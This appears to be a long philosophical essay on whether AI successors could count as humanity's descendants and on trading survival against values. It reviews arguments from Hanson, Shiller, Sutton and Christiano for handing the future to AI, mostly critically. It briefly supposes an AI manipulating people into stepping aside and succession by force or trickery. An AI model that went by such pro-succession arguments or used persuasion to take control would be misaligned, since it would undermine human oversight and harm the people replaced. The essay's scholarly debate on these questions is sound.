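Dismay at a change is weak evidence that the change is for the worse if people feel dismay at nearly every large change. Suppose they are dismayed by 90% of changes for the worse and 60% of changes for the better. If a change is equally likely to be either, their dismay raises the chance that it is for the worse only from 50% to 60%.

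But the example doesn't show that all values are equally good. It persuades us because we think letting women vote was an improvement. Someone with no standard for judging between 1500 and now would have no reason to call people in 1500 mistaken. The charge is a good reason to be less confident about our values, but we still have to use some of them to decide which changes to welcome.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a *reversal test* in 2006 to detect bias towards the way things are. Under this test, people who think that both increasing and decreasing something would be bad should explain why the present amount happens to be about right. If they can't, they may just be attached to what they know. Bostrom and Ord used the test on proposals to make people more intelligent, but it also works on traits that descendants might lose.

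Most people would regret a future with duller conscious experience and welcome one with richer experience, so they aren't just defending the present amount of consciousness. The same is probably true of curiosity and fairness. The case for keeping our tendency to favour family over strangers is more doubtful. If it would be terrible for our descendants to do this either a little less or a little more than we do, then our present level is right, which would be a remarkable coincidence without some explanation. There could be one, for instance that children need devoted parents while societies need impartial officials, but anyone defending the present level has to provide it.

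Bostrom and Ord added a further case for people who fear the change itself. In a version about curiosity, a pollutant is about to make everyone less curious, so people take a treatment that keeps them as they are. Years later the pollutant disappears, and anyone who stays on the treatment will become more curious than before. If it would be foolish to stop the treatment just to get back to the old level, more curiosity can't be bad in itself.

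The test applies only to traits that can go up or down, and replacing music with an art nobody has invented has no obvious opposite. It also wouldn't undermine Cohen's position, since he openly favours existing things and thinks he has reasons to. Even if someone fails the test, the change they oppose could still be bad.

A better reply to the charge of parochialism is that some changes are improvements for reasons that earlier people could have accepted. In the sixteenth century, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas used Christian beliefs that his opponents shared to argue against enslaving Native Americans. He had earlier suggested bringing African slaves to the colonies instead, but he came to regret this without changing his values, because he saw that the same objections applied.

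Changes caused by selection often fail this standard. If uploads that play can't afford computer time and disappear, nobody has shown them that play is worthless. The people of 1500 might be just as dismayed by what replaced them, but a patient critic could have given them reasons to reconsider. The standard is probably too strict to be the only one, since some real improvements may depend on ideas we can't yet understand. It is also hard to apply to a future that nobody has argued for.

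### Are AI systems our descendants?

AI systems are a hard case because they could keep much of our culture and none of our biology. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), Hanson calls future human-level AI systems "literally our descendants" and says that fearing them for their strangeness is an evolutionary mistake. He defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of that person code for their own and their descendants' behaviour, and says that most human "genes" in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. People are now giving AI systems tendencies towards things like laughter, friendship, law and inquiry, and he expects those systems to pass these tendencies on to the systems they build.

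He compares opponents of AI to people who would forbid anyone to leave Earth in case space settlers one day outnumbered those who stayed. Before anyone has left, the choice is between two possible sets of descendants, so there is no rival group to fear. But the settlers would start with human minds, so the comparison assumes much of what people doubt about AI.

*Are AIs really our descendants?* replies by asking which line of descent Hanson means. People have several, and machines would inherit their ideas but not their DNA unless someone preserved it. Someone who objects to being replaced by machines isn't necessarily making an evolutionary mistake, because they are defending one line of descent against competition from another. The post adds that Hanson's definition would also count the gut bacteria a person excretes as that person's descendants.

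Another response is that descent comes in degrees. Hanson and the people most afraid of AI both tend to talk as if future systems will be either wholly our descendants or not at all. But even in biology, a descendant ten generations on carries an average of about a thousandth of one ancestor's DNA, assuming no marriages between relatives. An AI system could also carry on much or little of our culture. If its developers chose values that were easy to program, it might carry on very little. If they passed on the values of a few influential people, everyone else might feel about the system as they would about a neighbour's child.

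This response also casts doubt on Hanson's claim about instinct, since natural selection has not made people support all offspring equally. Women are selective about who fathers their children, and men often care whether a child is theirs. Hanson also seems more worried about the Amish than about AI, though the Amish are much closer to him than any machine would be. He could consistently prefer AI systems if they kept the open inquiry that he fears the Amish would abandon, but he would then be judging successors by their traits rather than by whether they are descendants.

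A descendant could also inherit most of our traits without the ones most worth keeping. For example, a system might inherit 95% of our habits and beliefs but lack consciousness. If *Value is Fragile* is right, that lack would matter more than everything the system inherited.

### Should we make way for something better?

Hanson asks people to accept their strange descendants. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, goes further and argues that the decent thing would be to let humanity die out so that artificial creatures could live better lives with our resources.

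Shiller starts from the principle, which many people accept, that it is wrong to benefit ourselves a little by harming future generations far more, even if our choice also changes which people will exist. For example, we can't justify continuing to heat the planet by saying that the victims would otherwise never have been born. Shiller sees no clear line between refusing to harm future generations and helping them. He therefore argues that if we can make their lives much better by giving up comparatively little, we should, whoever they turn out to be. He concludes that if artificial creatures would have much better lives than humans and need fewer resources, we should create them instead of more humans.

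Suppose the land and energy that support one human life with a welfare of 50 could instead support five artificial lives with a welfare of 80 each. Total welfare would then be eight times as high. These figures are invented, but Shiller thinks a large difference is likely because humans use so much land and food.

In his proposal, people would have fewer children or none, and the last humans would have artificial companions. He rules out force and suicide, doesn't want to ban anyone from having children, and leaves open whether continuing the species would be wrong.

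His replies to objections rely on how much designers could control:

- If struggle and imperfection make life meaningful, artificial lives could include the right amount of both.
- If medicine could perfect humans, it would still probably be easier to start from scratch, and humans would still need more resources.
- If diversity is valuable, artificial creatures could be more varied than humans are, and a small human community could remain.

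Shiller assumes that our successors could be conscious and happy, fall in love, write novels and think about the nature of reality. They would meet the conditions of value and share the broad ideals, so his argument is a good test of whether anything else matters. Cohen would answer that humanity does, as the particular thing it is. Shiller regards attachment to one's species as a bias like favouring one's sex or race. But people don't usually count love for their own friends as that sort of bias, and attachment to humanity might resemble either. Cohen's answer also seems compatible with the small community that Shiller would allow, unless humanity's central place in the world is what deserves preserving.

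Shiller admits that sceptics could treat his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that designers will be able to choose whatever traits they like. His argument supports replacing humans only with creatures whose lives we know to be excellent, not with whichever systems happen to win a competition.

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues more modestly that such offspring could make our own lives more meaningful, partly by providing the collective afterlife that Scheffler thinks we need. This requires the offspring to live human-like lives, but it doesn't require humans to disappear.

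### A child or a corporation?

Christiano, who had argued that patient agents could keep up with ruthless rivals, asked in 2018 which AI systems would make good successors even if they didn't try to do what people wanted. He counted a successor as good if he would rather put it in control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an AI system that does what people want. If extinction is worth 0 and the obedient system 100, a good successor has to be worth more than 90.

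Christiano thinks people often imagine AI systems as children who will grow up and make their own strange art. He finds it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. He also thinks sympathy tends to make people confuse whether a system is conscious and can be mistreated with whether it wants good things to happen. The second question matters more for what the system would do with the stars, so people might owe kindness to a system that they would be foolish to put in charge.

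Developers will be able to make systems that seem to deserve sympathy whether or not they do. A corporation-like AI could be better than people at seeming human, and anyone who doubted it would look cruel. But Christiano accepts that people could also mistreat systems that do deserve sympathy.

He still thinks some successors would be good without having been designed to share our values. In his deliberately far-fetched example, people simulate a planet until intelligent life evolves there, then give that civilisation control of the real world. If it arose in much the same way as ours, he finds it hard to see why its future should matter less. He would hand over control only to a civilisation that would have been willing to do the same for others. One reader objected that we would favour such a civilisation only because we expected its values to resemble ours, which is the usual reason for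 considering a successor good.

Christiano guessed that good successors could recover about a quarter of the value that people would otherwise lose by building AI systems with the wrong goals. He said more thought might reduce this figure to zero or raise it above 90%. Either way, he would prefer a system that leaves people in control, because they could then think longer before doing anything irreversible.

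An essay from Forethought is more favorable to handing control to AI systems that reflect well about morality. It argues that if there are objective values, we should usually follow them even when they conflict with what we want, and that if there are none, reflective systems will produce an improved version of human values. The second claim holds only if the systems start from human values, because a system that started from a goal like profit could reflect for a long time and only refine that goal.

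### If succession is coming anyway

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on how machines learn from experience, thinks people should welcome succession. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession by AI systems or enhanced humans is inevitable, for four reasons. Humanity has no single authority or agreed view of how to run the world. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. They won't stop at the human level. And over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

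Sutton describes this as a great transition in the universe, from things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to things that intelligent beings design. He says we can choose whether to see AI systems as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear. In a February talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) again called AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and said people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

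Patel accepted the four steps but not the attitude. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. The Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, he said, and even a Russian tired of the tsar would have wanted to know what was coming. He suggested treating AI systems the way good parents treat their children, whom they try to make honest and unwilling to do harm without planning their careers. Sutton accepted that parents teach general principles but doubted that everyone could agree on universal values. He also thought change should be voluntary.

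Patel seems right that kinship settles very little, because calling a system our offspring doesn't make it conscious or kind. Sutton's wish for voluntary change also fits badly with his argument that succession is inevitable, since the four steps would go ahead whether or not most people agreed. Even if nobody can stop succession, people may be able to influence their successors' traits.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, offers an unflattering explanation of why such views appeal to people. He argues that developers who know their work may be dangerous feel a painful tension, because they also want to see themselves as heroes. The idea that AI systems are our worthy heirs removes the tension, so it can spread whether or not it is true. This selection among ideas is a reason to distrust the popularity of succession as evidence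 for it. It doesn't refute Sutton or Shiller, since a comforting belief can be true, and the belief that humans are irreplaceable is comforting too.

Kulveit's direct objections are more useful. He says advocates often argue that some kind of succession might one day be good, then act as if they had shown that the likely kind would be. Shiller's paper supports only the first claim. Kulveit adds that people could become much wiser, individually and together, before making a decision they can't reverse. Most people also want their children to inherit the future, so in practice succession would probably require force or trickery. And an AI system that persuades people to step aside may have become better at persuasion without learning anything about ethics. This matters for the test of reasons that earlier people could accept, because a good enough manipulator could get them to accept almost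 anything.

### Must the traits come from us?

Suppose all humans die tomorrow, and aliens who never heard of us later fill the galaxy. By coincidence, they are conscious, loving, fair and curious in exactly the ways we would hope for. In another future, our own descendants fill the galaxy and live the same way. The trait criterion ranks these futures equally, apart from the deaths, if resemblance is enough, but counts only our descendants' future as a success if traits have to be handed down.

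Derek Parfit's work on personal identity helps with this question. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that what matters in a person's survival is the psychological links to someone later, such as memories, intentions and character, rather than identity itself. He imagined a machine that destroys your body and builds an exact copy on Mars. On his view, this is about as good as ordinary survival, because any cause of the links will do. But the links do need a cause, so a stranger who happened to have memories just like yours wouldn't be continuing your life.

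Applied to civilisations, this suggests that it matters little whether values pass through genes, schools or the training of an AI system. But the aliens, however admirable, would not be continuing anything of ours.

Parfit also imagined surgeons putting each half of your brain into a different body, and both people waking up with your memories and character. They can't both be you, since they are two different people, but he thought you would have lost nothing that matters. Humans and AI systems could similarly both carry on our civilisation. People could then ask how much of what matters each has kept, instead of which one is "really" humanity.

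He distinguished direct links, which he called *connectedness*, from overlapping chains of them, which he called *continuity*. You may remember little of being six, but a chain of overlapping links through the years between still joins you to that child. Suppose each generation keeps 95% of the previous generation's values and never recovers what it drops. After 10 generations, 60% of the original values remain. After 50, about 8% remain, and after 100, less than 1%. Each generation would share most of its parents' values, so continuity would be unbroken, but the hundredth would share almost none of the first generation's values. The trait criterion therefore requires direct resemblance across the whole period, at least in the traits that matter most.

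The analogy between a civilisation and a person is imperfect because a civilisation can change completely without anyone dying. A civilisation's survival may therefore matter less than a person's.

In practice, inheritance will probably matter even to people who care only that our descendants resemble us. Yudkowsky wants reliable inheritance because he doesn't expect human values to appear by chance. Christiano's simulated civilisation is a possible exception, since similar conditions might produce similar values without any teaching, but nobody knows how often that would happen.

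Another of Parfit's cases concerns values directly. A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman expects to inherit large estates. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that he will lose his ideals as he grows older. He signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks, and says that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing.

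Fairness and the relief of suffering don't depend on who brings them about, so aliens could achieve them as well as our descendants could. Similarly, if someone wants peasants to have land, it would serve the peasants just as well if a stranger gave it to them. A language, a religion or an unfinished science is different, because only people who had received it from us could carry it on.

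## How much change is survival worth?

A change is worth making for the sake of survival if it increases the product of the chance of surviving and the value of what survives. If a change raises a civilisation's chance of lasting from 80% to 90%, for example, it is worth making as long as the civilisation loses less than a ninth of its value. People who combine the survival and trait criteria in other ways will reach different answers. Over long periods, the result depends mostly on whether the civilisation ever stops losing value.

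### Four ways to combine the criteria

Someone who puts survival first chooses whatever is most likely to leave descendants and considers traits only to break ties. They would give up consciousness for a 0.1% better chance of leaving descendants. Someone who puts traits first considers survival only to break ties, like a religious order that would rather close than relax its rule. This can make sense for an order, because its members can live on outside it, but when a civilisation ends, nobody is left to practise the traits it refused to give up.

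A less extreme approach is to set a minimum standard, such as descendants remaining conscious and having lives worth living, and maximise the chance of having descendants who meet it. Bostrom's *Maxipok* rule, for example, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, so an economy of unconscious machines wouldn't qualify. But the rule doesn't take into account how good the future is above the minimum.

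*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example where Maxipok goes wrong. A world government would remove a 1% risk that terrorists kill everyone with engineered diseases, but it would also make the future permanently 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours the government, even though the future's expected value is higher without it (0.99 × 1 = 0.99) than with it (1 × 0.95 = 0.95).

Ignoring everything above the minimum would do little harm if nearly all futures were either excellent or almost worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* doubts this. A permanent dictator could produce a future of almost any value in between, depending on what he wanted, and groups that settled different parts of space could use their shares well or badly. One reader of *Against Maxipok*, a forum post that makes the same case, objected that most permanent mistakes of this kind would leave the future less than a tenth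 as good as it could have been. If so, those mistakes would already count as existential catastrophes, and Maxipok and multiplication would usually lead to the same choices.

To multiply, people must put a number on how much a changed future is worth. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines such numbers through gambles. One future is worth half as much as another if having it for certain is as good as a coin toss between the better future and extinction. So anyone who says a change would make the future a fifth less valuable is saying they would accept up to a 20% risk of extinction to prevent it. When they think about it this way, some people who complain about a change may find that they mind it much less than they thought.

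### A rigid civilisation and an adaptive one

Suppose that a rigid civilisation has a 99% chance of surviving each century and keeps all its valued traits. An adaptive one has a 99.9% chance, but keeps only 98% of the value of its traits each century. These figures are illustrative. After n centuries, multiplication gives:

rigid = 0.99ⁿ

adaptive = 0.999ⁿ × 0.98ⁿ

The table shows which civilisation each approach prefers. The minimum is 40% of the original value. In the last column, the adaptive civilisation stops losing value after about 34 centuries, when it is down to half.

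| Approach | After 10 centuries | After 100 centuries | After 100 centuries, if the loss stops at half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival first | Adaptive (0.99 to 0.90) | Adaptive (0.90 to 0.37) | Adaptive (0.90 to 0.37) |
| Traits first | Rigid (1 to 0.82) | Rigid (1 to 0.13) | Rigid (1 to 0.50) |
| Minimum, then survival | Adaptive | Rigid | Adaptive |
| Multiplication | Rigid (0.90 to 0.81) | Rigid (0.37 to 0.12) | Adaptive (0.45 to 0.37) |

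If the loss never stops, the rigid civilisation's expected value falls by 1% a century and the adaptive one's by about 2.1%, so the rigid one always stays ahead. The adaptive one could lead only if its traits lost less than about 0.9% of their value each century. But if the loss stops at any floor above zero, the adaptive civilisation's expected value falls by only 0.1% a century from then on, while the rigid one's still falls by 1%, so the adaptive one eventually overtakes it. This takes about 77 centuries if the floor is half the original value, 254 if it is a tenth and 509 if it is a hundredth.

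The floor also determines which civilisation is better for someone who cares about the whole of history rather than its state at one date. The rigid civilisation can expect the equivalent of 99 centuries at full value. The adaptive one can expect about 47 without a floor and about 507 with a floor at half value.

The two histories are identical for the first 34 centuries, so nobody could tell by watching during that time which case they were in. Someone who cares about the state of things after 100 centuries should choose the adaptive civilisation only if they are at least 74% sure that the loss will stop at half. This threshold falls to 30% for 200 centuries and 2% for 500.

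This advantage depends on the rigid civilisation facing the same danger for ever. Shulman, whom MacAskill quotes in the discussion under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, thinks the risk of extinction will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries, as technology protects people from disasters and they spread through space. If the rigid civilisation became completely safe after ten centuries, it would keep a value of 0.90 from then on, and an adaptive one with a floor at half could never catch up. Rigidity is therefore better if the danger is temporary, and adaptation is better if the danger is permanent but the adaptive civilisation eventually stops losing value.

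A floor could exist because some traits help their holders survive, so selection protects those traits. Otherwise, people would have to protect them deliberately, perhaps with the technology that could make lock-in feasible.

### Small concessions

Most civilisations would face many small choices between rigidity and adaptation rather than a single large one, and each adaptation would give up a little in exchange for some safety. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that slight modifications to each generation could soon make humanity unrecognisable if each change led to more in the same direction.

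A series of concessions, however long, is worthwhile by the first generation's standards if each concession raises the chance of survival by a larger proportion than it lowers value, measured by those same standards. The series may not be worthwhile by those standards if each generation instead measures the loss by its own, which earlier concessions have already changed.

Suppose that each generation faces a 3% risk of extinction and can remove it by giving something up. Each thinks the concession costs 2% of the future's value, so each accepts. The first generation would have put the cost of each one at 5%, because it still cared about things that its descendants have stopped missing. After 20 generations, its verdict would be:

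accept every concession: 0.95²⁰ = 0.36

refuse every concession: 0.97²⁰ = 0.54

The first generation would rather have taken the risk, even though each later choice seemed reasonable to the descendants who made it. By those descendants' own figures, the series of choices has kept 67% of the future's value.

Our descendants' contentment wouldn't settle whether survival was worth the change. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare our judgements of the future to the *hedonic treadmill*, on which people get what they wanted and then adjust their expectations. They add that people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, so that they are satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances".

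Competition makes the problem worse because it can cancel the benefit of a concession, as in Alexander's multipolar traps. Uploads that gave up play would be safer only until their rivals did the same, and would then have to decide whether to give up friendship too. Before accepting a concession, people should therefore ask whether it would still be worthwhile after every rival had copied it.

One safeguard is to track the total change, with each generation comparing its world with the original as well as with its parents' world. If people decide to lose no more than half the original value over 100 centuries, they can lose only about 0.7% in each. They would need some record of what the original felt like to live in, and books might not be enough. The first generation shouldn't have a veto, since people in 1500 would have counted some of our improvements as losses. But each generation would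 have to justify all the change since the original, which is much harder than justifying only the latest change.

### Surviving or flourishing?

People who want to improve the long-run future face a similar choice about where to put their effort. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) divides the work into Surviving, which means avoiding catastrophes that would leave the future worth almost nothing, and Flourishing, which means improving the future we get if we avoid them. He argues that the two deserve roughly similar priority, although people who work on the long-term future have mostly focused on survival.

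Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) models the expected value of the future as proportional to S × F. S is the chance that no near-worthless future is locked in this century. F is the expected value of the future if such a lock-in is avoided and civilisation also survives later centuries. Extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1. "Best feasible" means better than 99.99% of the ways things might go.

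MacAskill's illustrative figures are 80% for S and 10% for F, which he says are close to his own views. Removing all the risk would gain 20% × 10% = 2% of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as it could be, while leaving the risk alone, would gain 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk completely. In general, the ratio is:

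S × (1 − F) / (F × (1 − S))

| S | F | Gain from removing all the risk | Gain from reaching the best feasible future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

These ratios measure how much is at stake but leave out how much anyone can achieve. Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival but also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, so the two roughly cancel out. Survival is less neglected because people already have strong reasons to avoid dying. The American government values a life at about $10 million, and at that figure Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all, while hardly anyone would pay much to prevent a subtle moral mistake thousands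 of years from now.

The argument depends heavily on F being low. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that a serious failure in any one of them ruins it. Yudkowsky made a similar argument. If five independent factors are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5, but the average product is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th scores about 0.48.

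They apply this to a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people who live in peace on an unspoiled Earth. This utopia could still fall far short if its people mistreated digital minds, for example, or if a good future needed to be vastly larger. On views that add up value across space, a perfect society that filled only our galaxy would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

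If this is right, a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than a guarantee of many futures that seem wonderful. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitive, and many people will take it as a reason to reject the theory. The obvious alternative is that value has a ceiling and a common-sense utopia comes close to it. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit. If good futures could add only a little value while others could be almost endlessly bad, even a tiny chance of a terrible future could make survival a bad bet.

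A good future could be a narrow target and people might still hit it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim for them. It argues that most people are unlikely to aim for the best future the way engineers aim for flight. Small moral disagreements could grow as people reflect, as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will be far apart after 100 miles. Past moral agreement may also have come from pressure rather than insight. The Mormon Church, for instance, gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the American government.

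Forethought thinks the most likely route to a mostly great future is for some people to reach the right views and then bargain with everyone else. MacAskill once put F below 1%. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of these arguments, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis.

### Objections to the model

In the model, F is positive. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a negative future, though people could easily create one by spreading suffering animals through space or mistreating digital minds. If F were negative, reducing the risk of extinction would make things worse. MacAskill agreed with a reader that survival could be bad, but noted that particular attempts to promote flourishing could also backfire. He doesn't expect wild animals to matter much, because digital beings could outnumber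 them by more than a billion to one in our solar system alone.

Another reader thought that anyone who had studied AI alignment closely would put the risk of disaster well above 10%. Others answered that pessimists are more likely to enter the field. MacAskill warns that his argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely, but the formula can support it even at high levels of risk. If F is 10%, more is at stake in flourishing than in survival as long as S is above 10%. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of catastrophe still gets a ratio of 2.25.

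Some readers objected that surviving one century isn't enough without lasting safety. MacAskill replied that later risks reduce the value of both kinds of work equally, so they don't affect the comparison. His reply holds only because the model assumes, for simplicity, that nobody can influence those later risks. The assumption fails for the adaptive civilisation, which gives up valued traits to become safer in every later century.

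Forethought also argues that worlds in need of saving tend to have worse futures. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the odds are 38 to 2 that the world is badly run. The future they save is then worth 1.9% on average, compared with an average of 10% across the two worlds.

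One reader replied that competition might make the world both more dangerous and better, because rivalry between companies, scientists and countries has produced so much progress. A world with one ruler might be safer but have a less valuable future. MacAskill accepted much of the history but doubted that it was a good guide, since future societies may no longer differ much in how fast they develop. He also pointed out that if value is a product of factors, its expected value is higher when the factors succeed or fail together, as they might under a single decision-maker. For example, if two factors each have a 50% chance of being 1 and are otherwise 0, their expected product is 0.25 if they are independent and 0.5 if they always match. But this argument favours a single ruler only if the ruler is as likely to succeed as everyone else would be, and MacAskill said he felt torn about it.

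The most practical objection is that people can't predict what will help. According to *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a space treaty signed now could be worse than one written later with better advice. MacAskill regards the difficulty of making progress as the strongest argument against his view, and it is why he doesn't claim that flourishing should take priority over survival.

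### When nobody knows which traits matter

Every calculation so far has assumed that somebody can say how much a trait is worth. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the dominant approach to existential risk measures lost value by utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people don't share. (Transhumanists favour using technology to change human nature.) A change that loses 2% of the value by those standards could be ruinous by other people's standards.

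Keeping everything as it is would also be a moral gamble. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of machines that feel constant bliss but have no real independence and never grow. That future would be close to ideal if only pleasant experience matters, but close to worthless if friendship and knowledge matter too. People who refused to build it would therefore risk losing a nearly ideal future. Researchers have no agreed way to compare how much is at stake on different moral theories, so nobody can simply average the theories' verdicts.

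When people can at least put rough odds on a trait's importance, they can see whether it is worth waiting. Suppose that giving up privacy would raise a civilisation's chance of survival from 80% to 95%. Its members think there is a 70% chance that this would cost nothing of value and a 30% chance that it would halve the value of the future. Their options are worth:

keep privacy: 0.80

give it up now: 0.95 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.81

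find out first, then choose: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.905

The two options look almost equally good now, but finding out first is better than choosing immediately, as long as the delay adds less than about an 11% risk of extinction. If further thought would never settle the question, waiting would only add danger. They also wouldn't need to wait if they could give up privacy now and restore it later. But people who had grown up without privacy might not want it back, so a technically reversible change could become permanent.

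Uncertainty is therefore a reason to keep options open when a loss would be permanent, people expect to learn more, and delay is fairly safe. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests international agreements to slow the development of AGI and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. Both would give people more time to think before a decision became permanent. MacAskill calls a good stopping place *viatopia*, a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards the best futures, whatever they turn out to be. He thinks it would probably have very little existential risk, many moral views and careful ways of making major decisions.

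Waiting is much less attractive under strong competition. A group that pauses to decide whether to keep privacy may lose to one that has already abolished it. Even if the group survives, competition may change its members' values before they decide.

People who can't wait could try both answers in different places. If half of a civilisation's settlements were rigid and half adaptive, with the survival rates in the earlier example, there would be a 94% chance that at least one half lasted 100 centuries if their risks were independent. The expected value would be 0.24 if the adaptive half's losses never stopped and 0.41 if they stopped at half. Both figures are lower than people would get by choosing correctly, but well above the 0.12 they would get if they made everyone adaptive and the losses never stopped. The rigid half could also teach the adaptive half what it had lost. For this to work,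 the adaptive settlements would have to leave the rigid ones enough room to survive and still be willing to learn from them.
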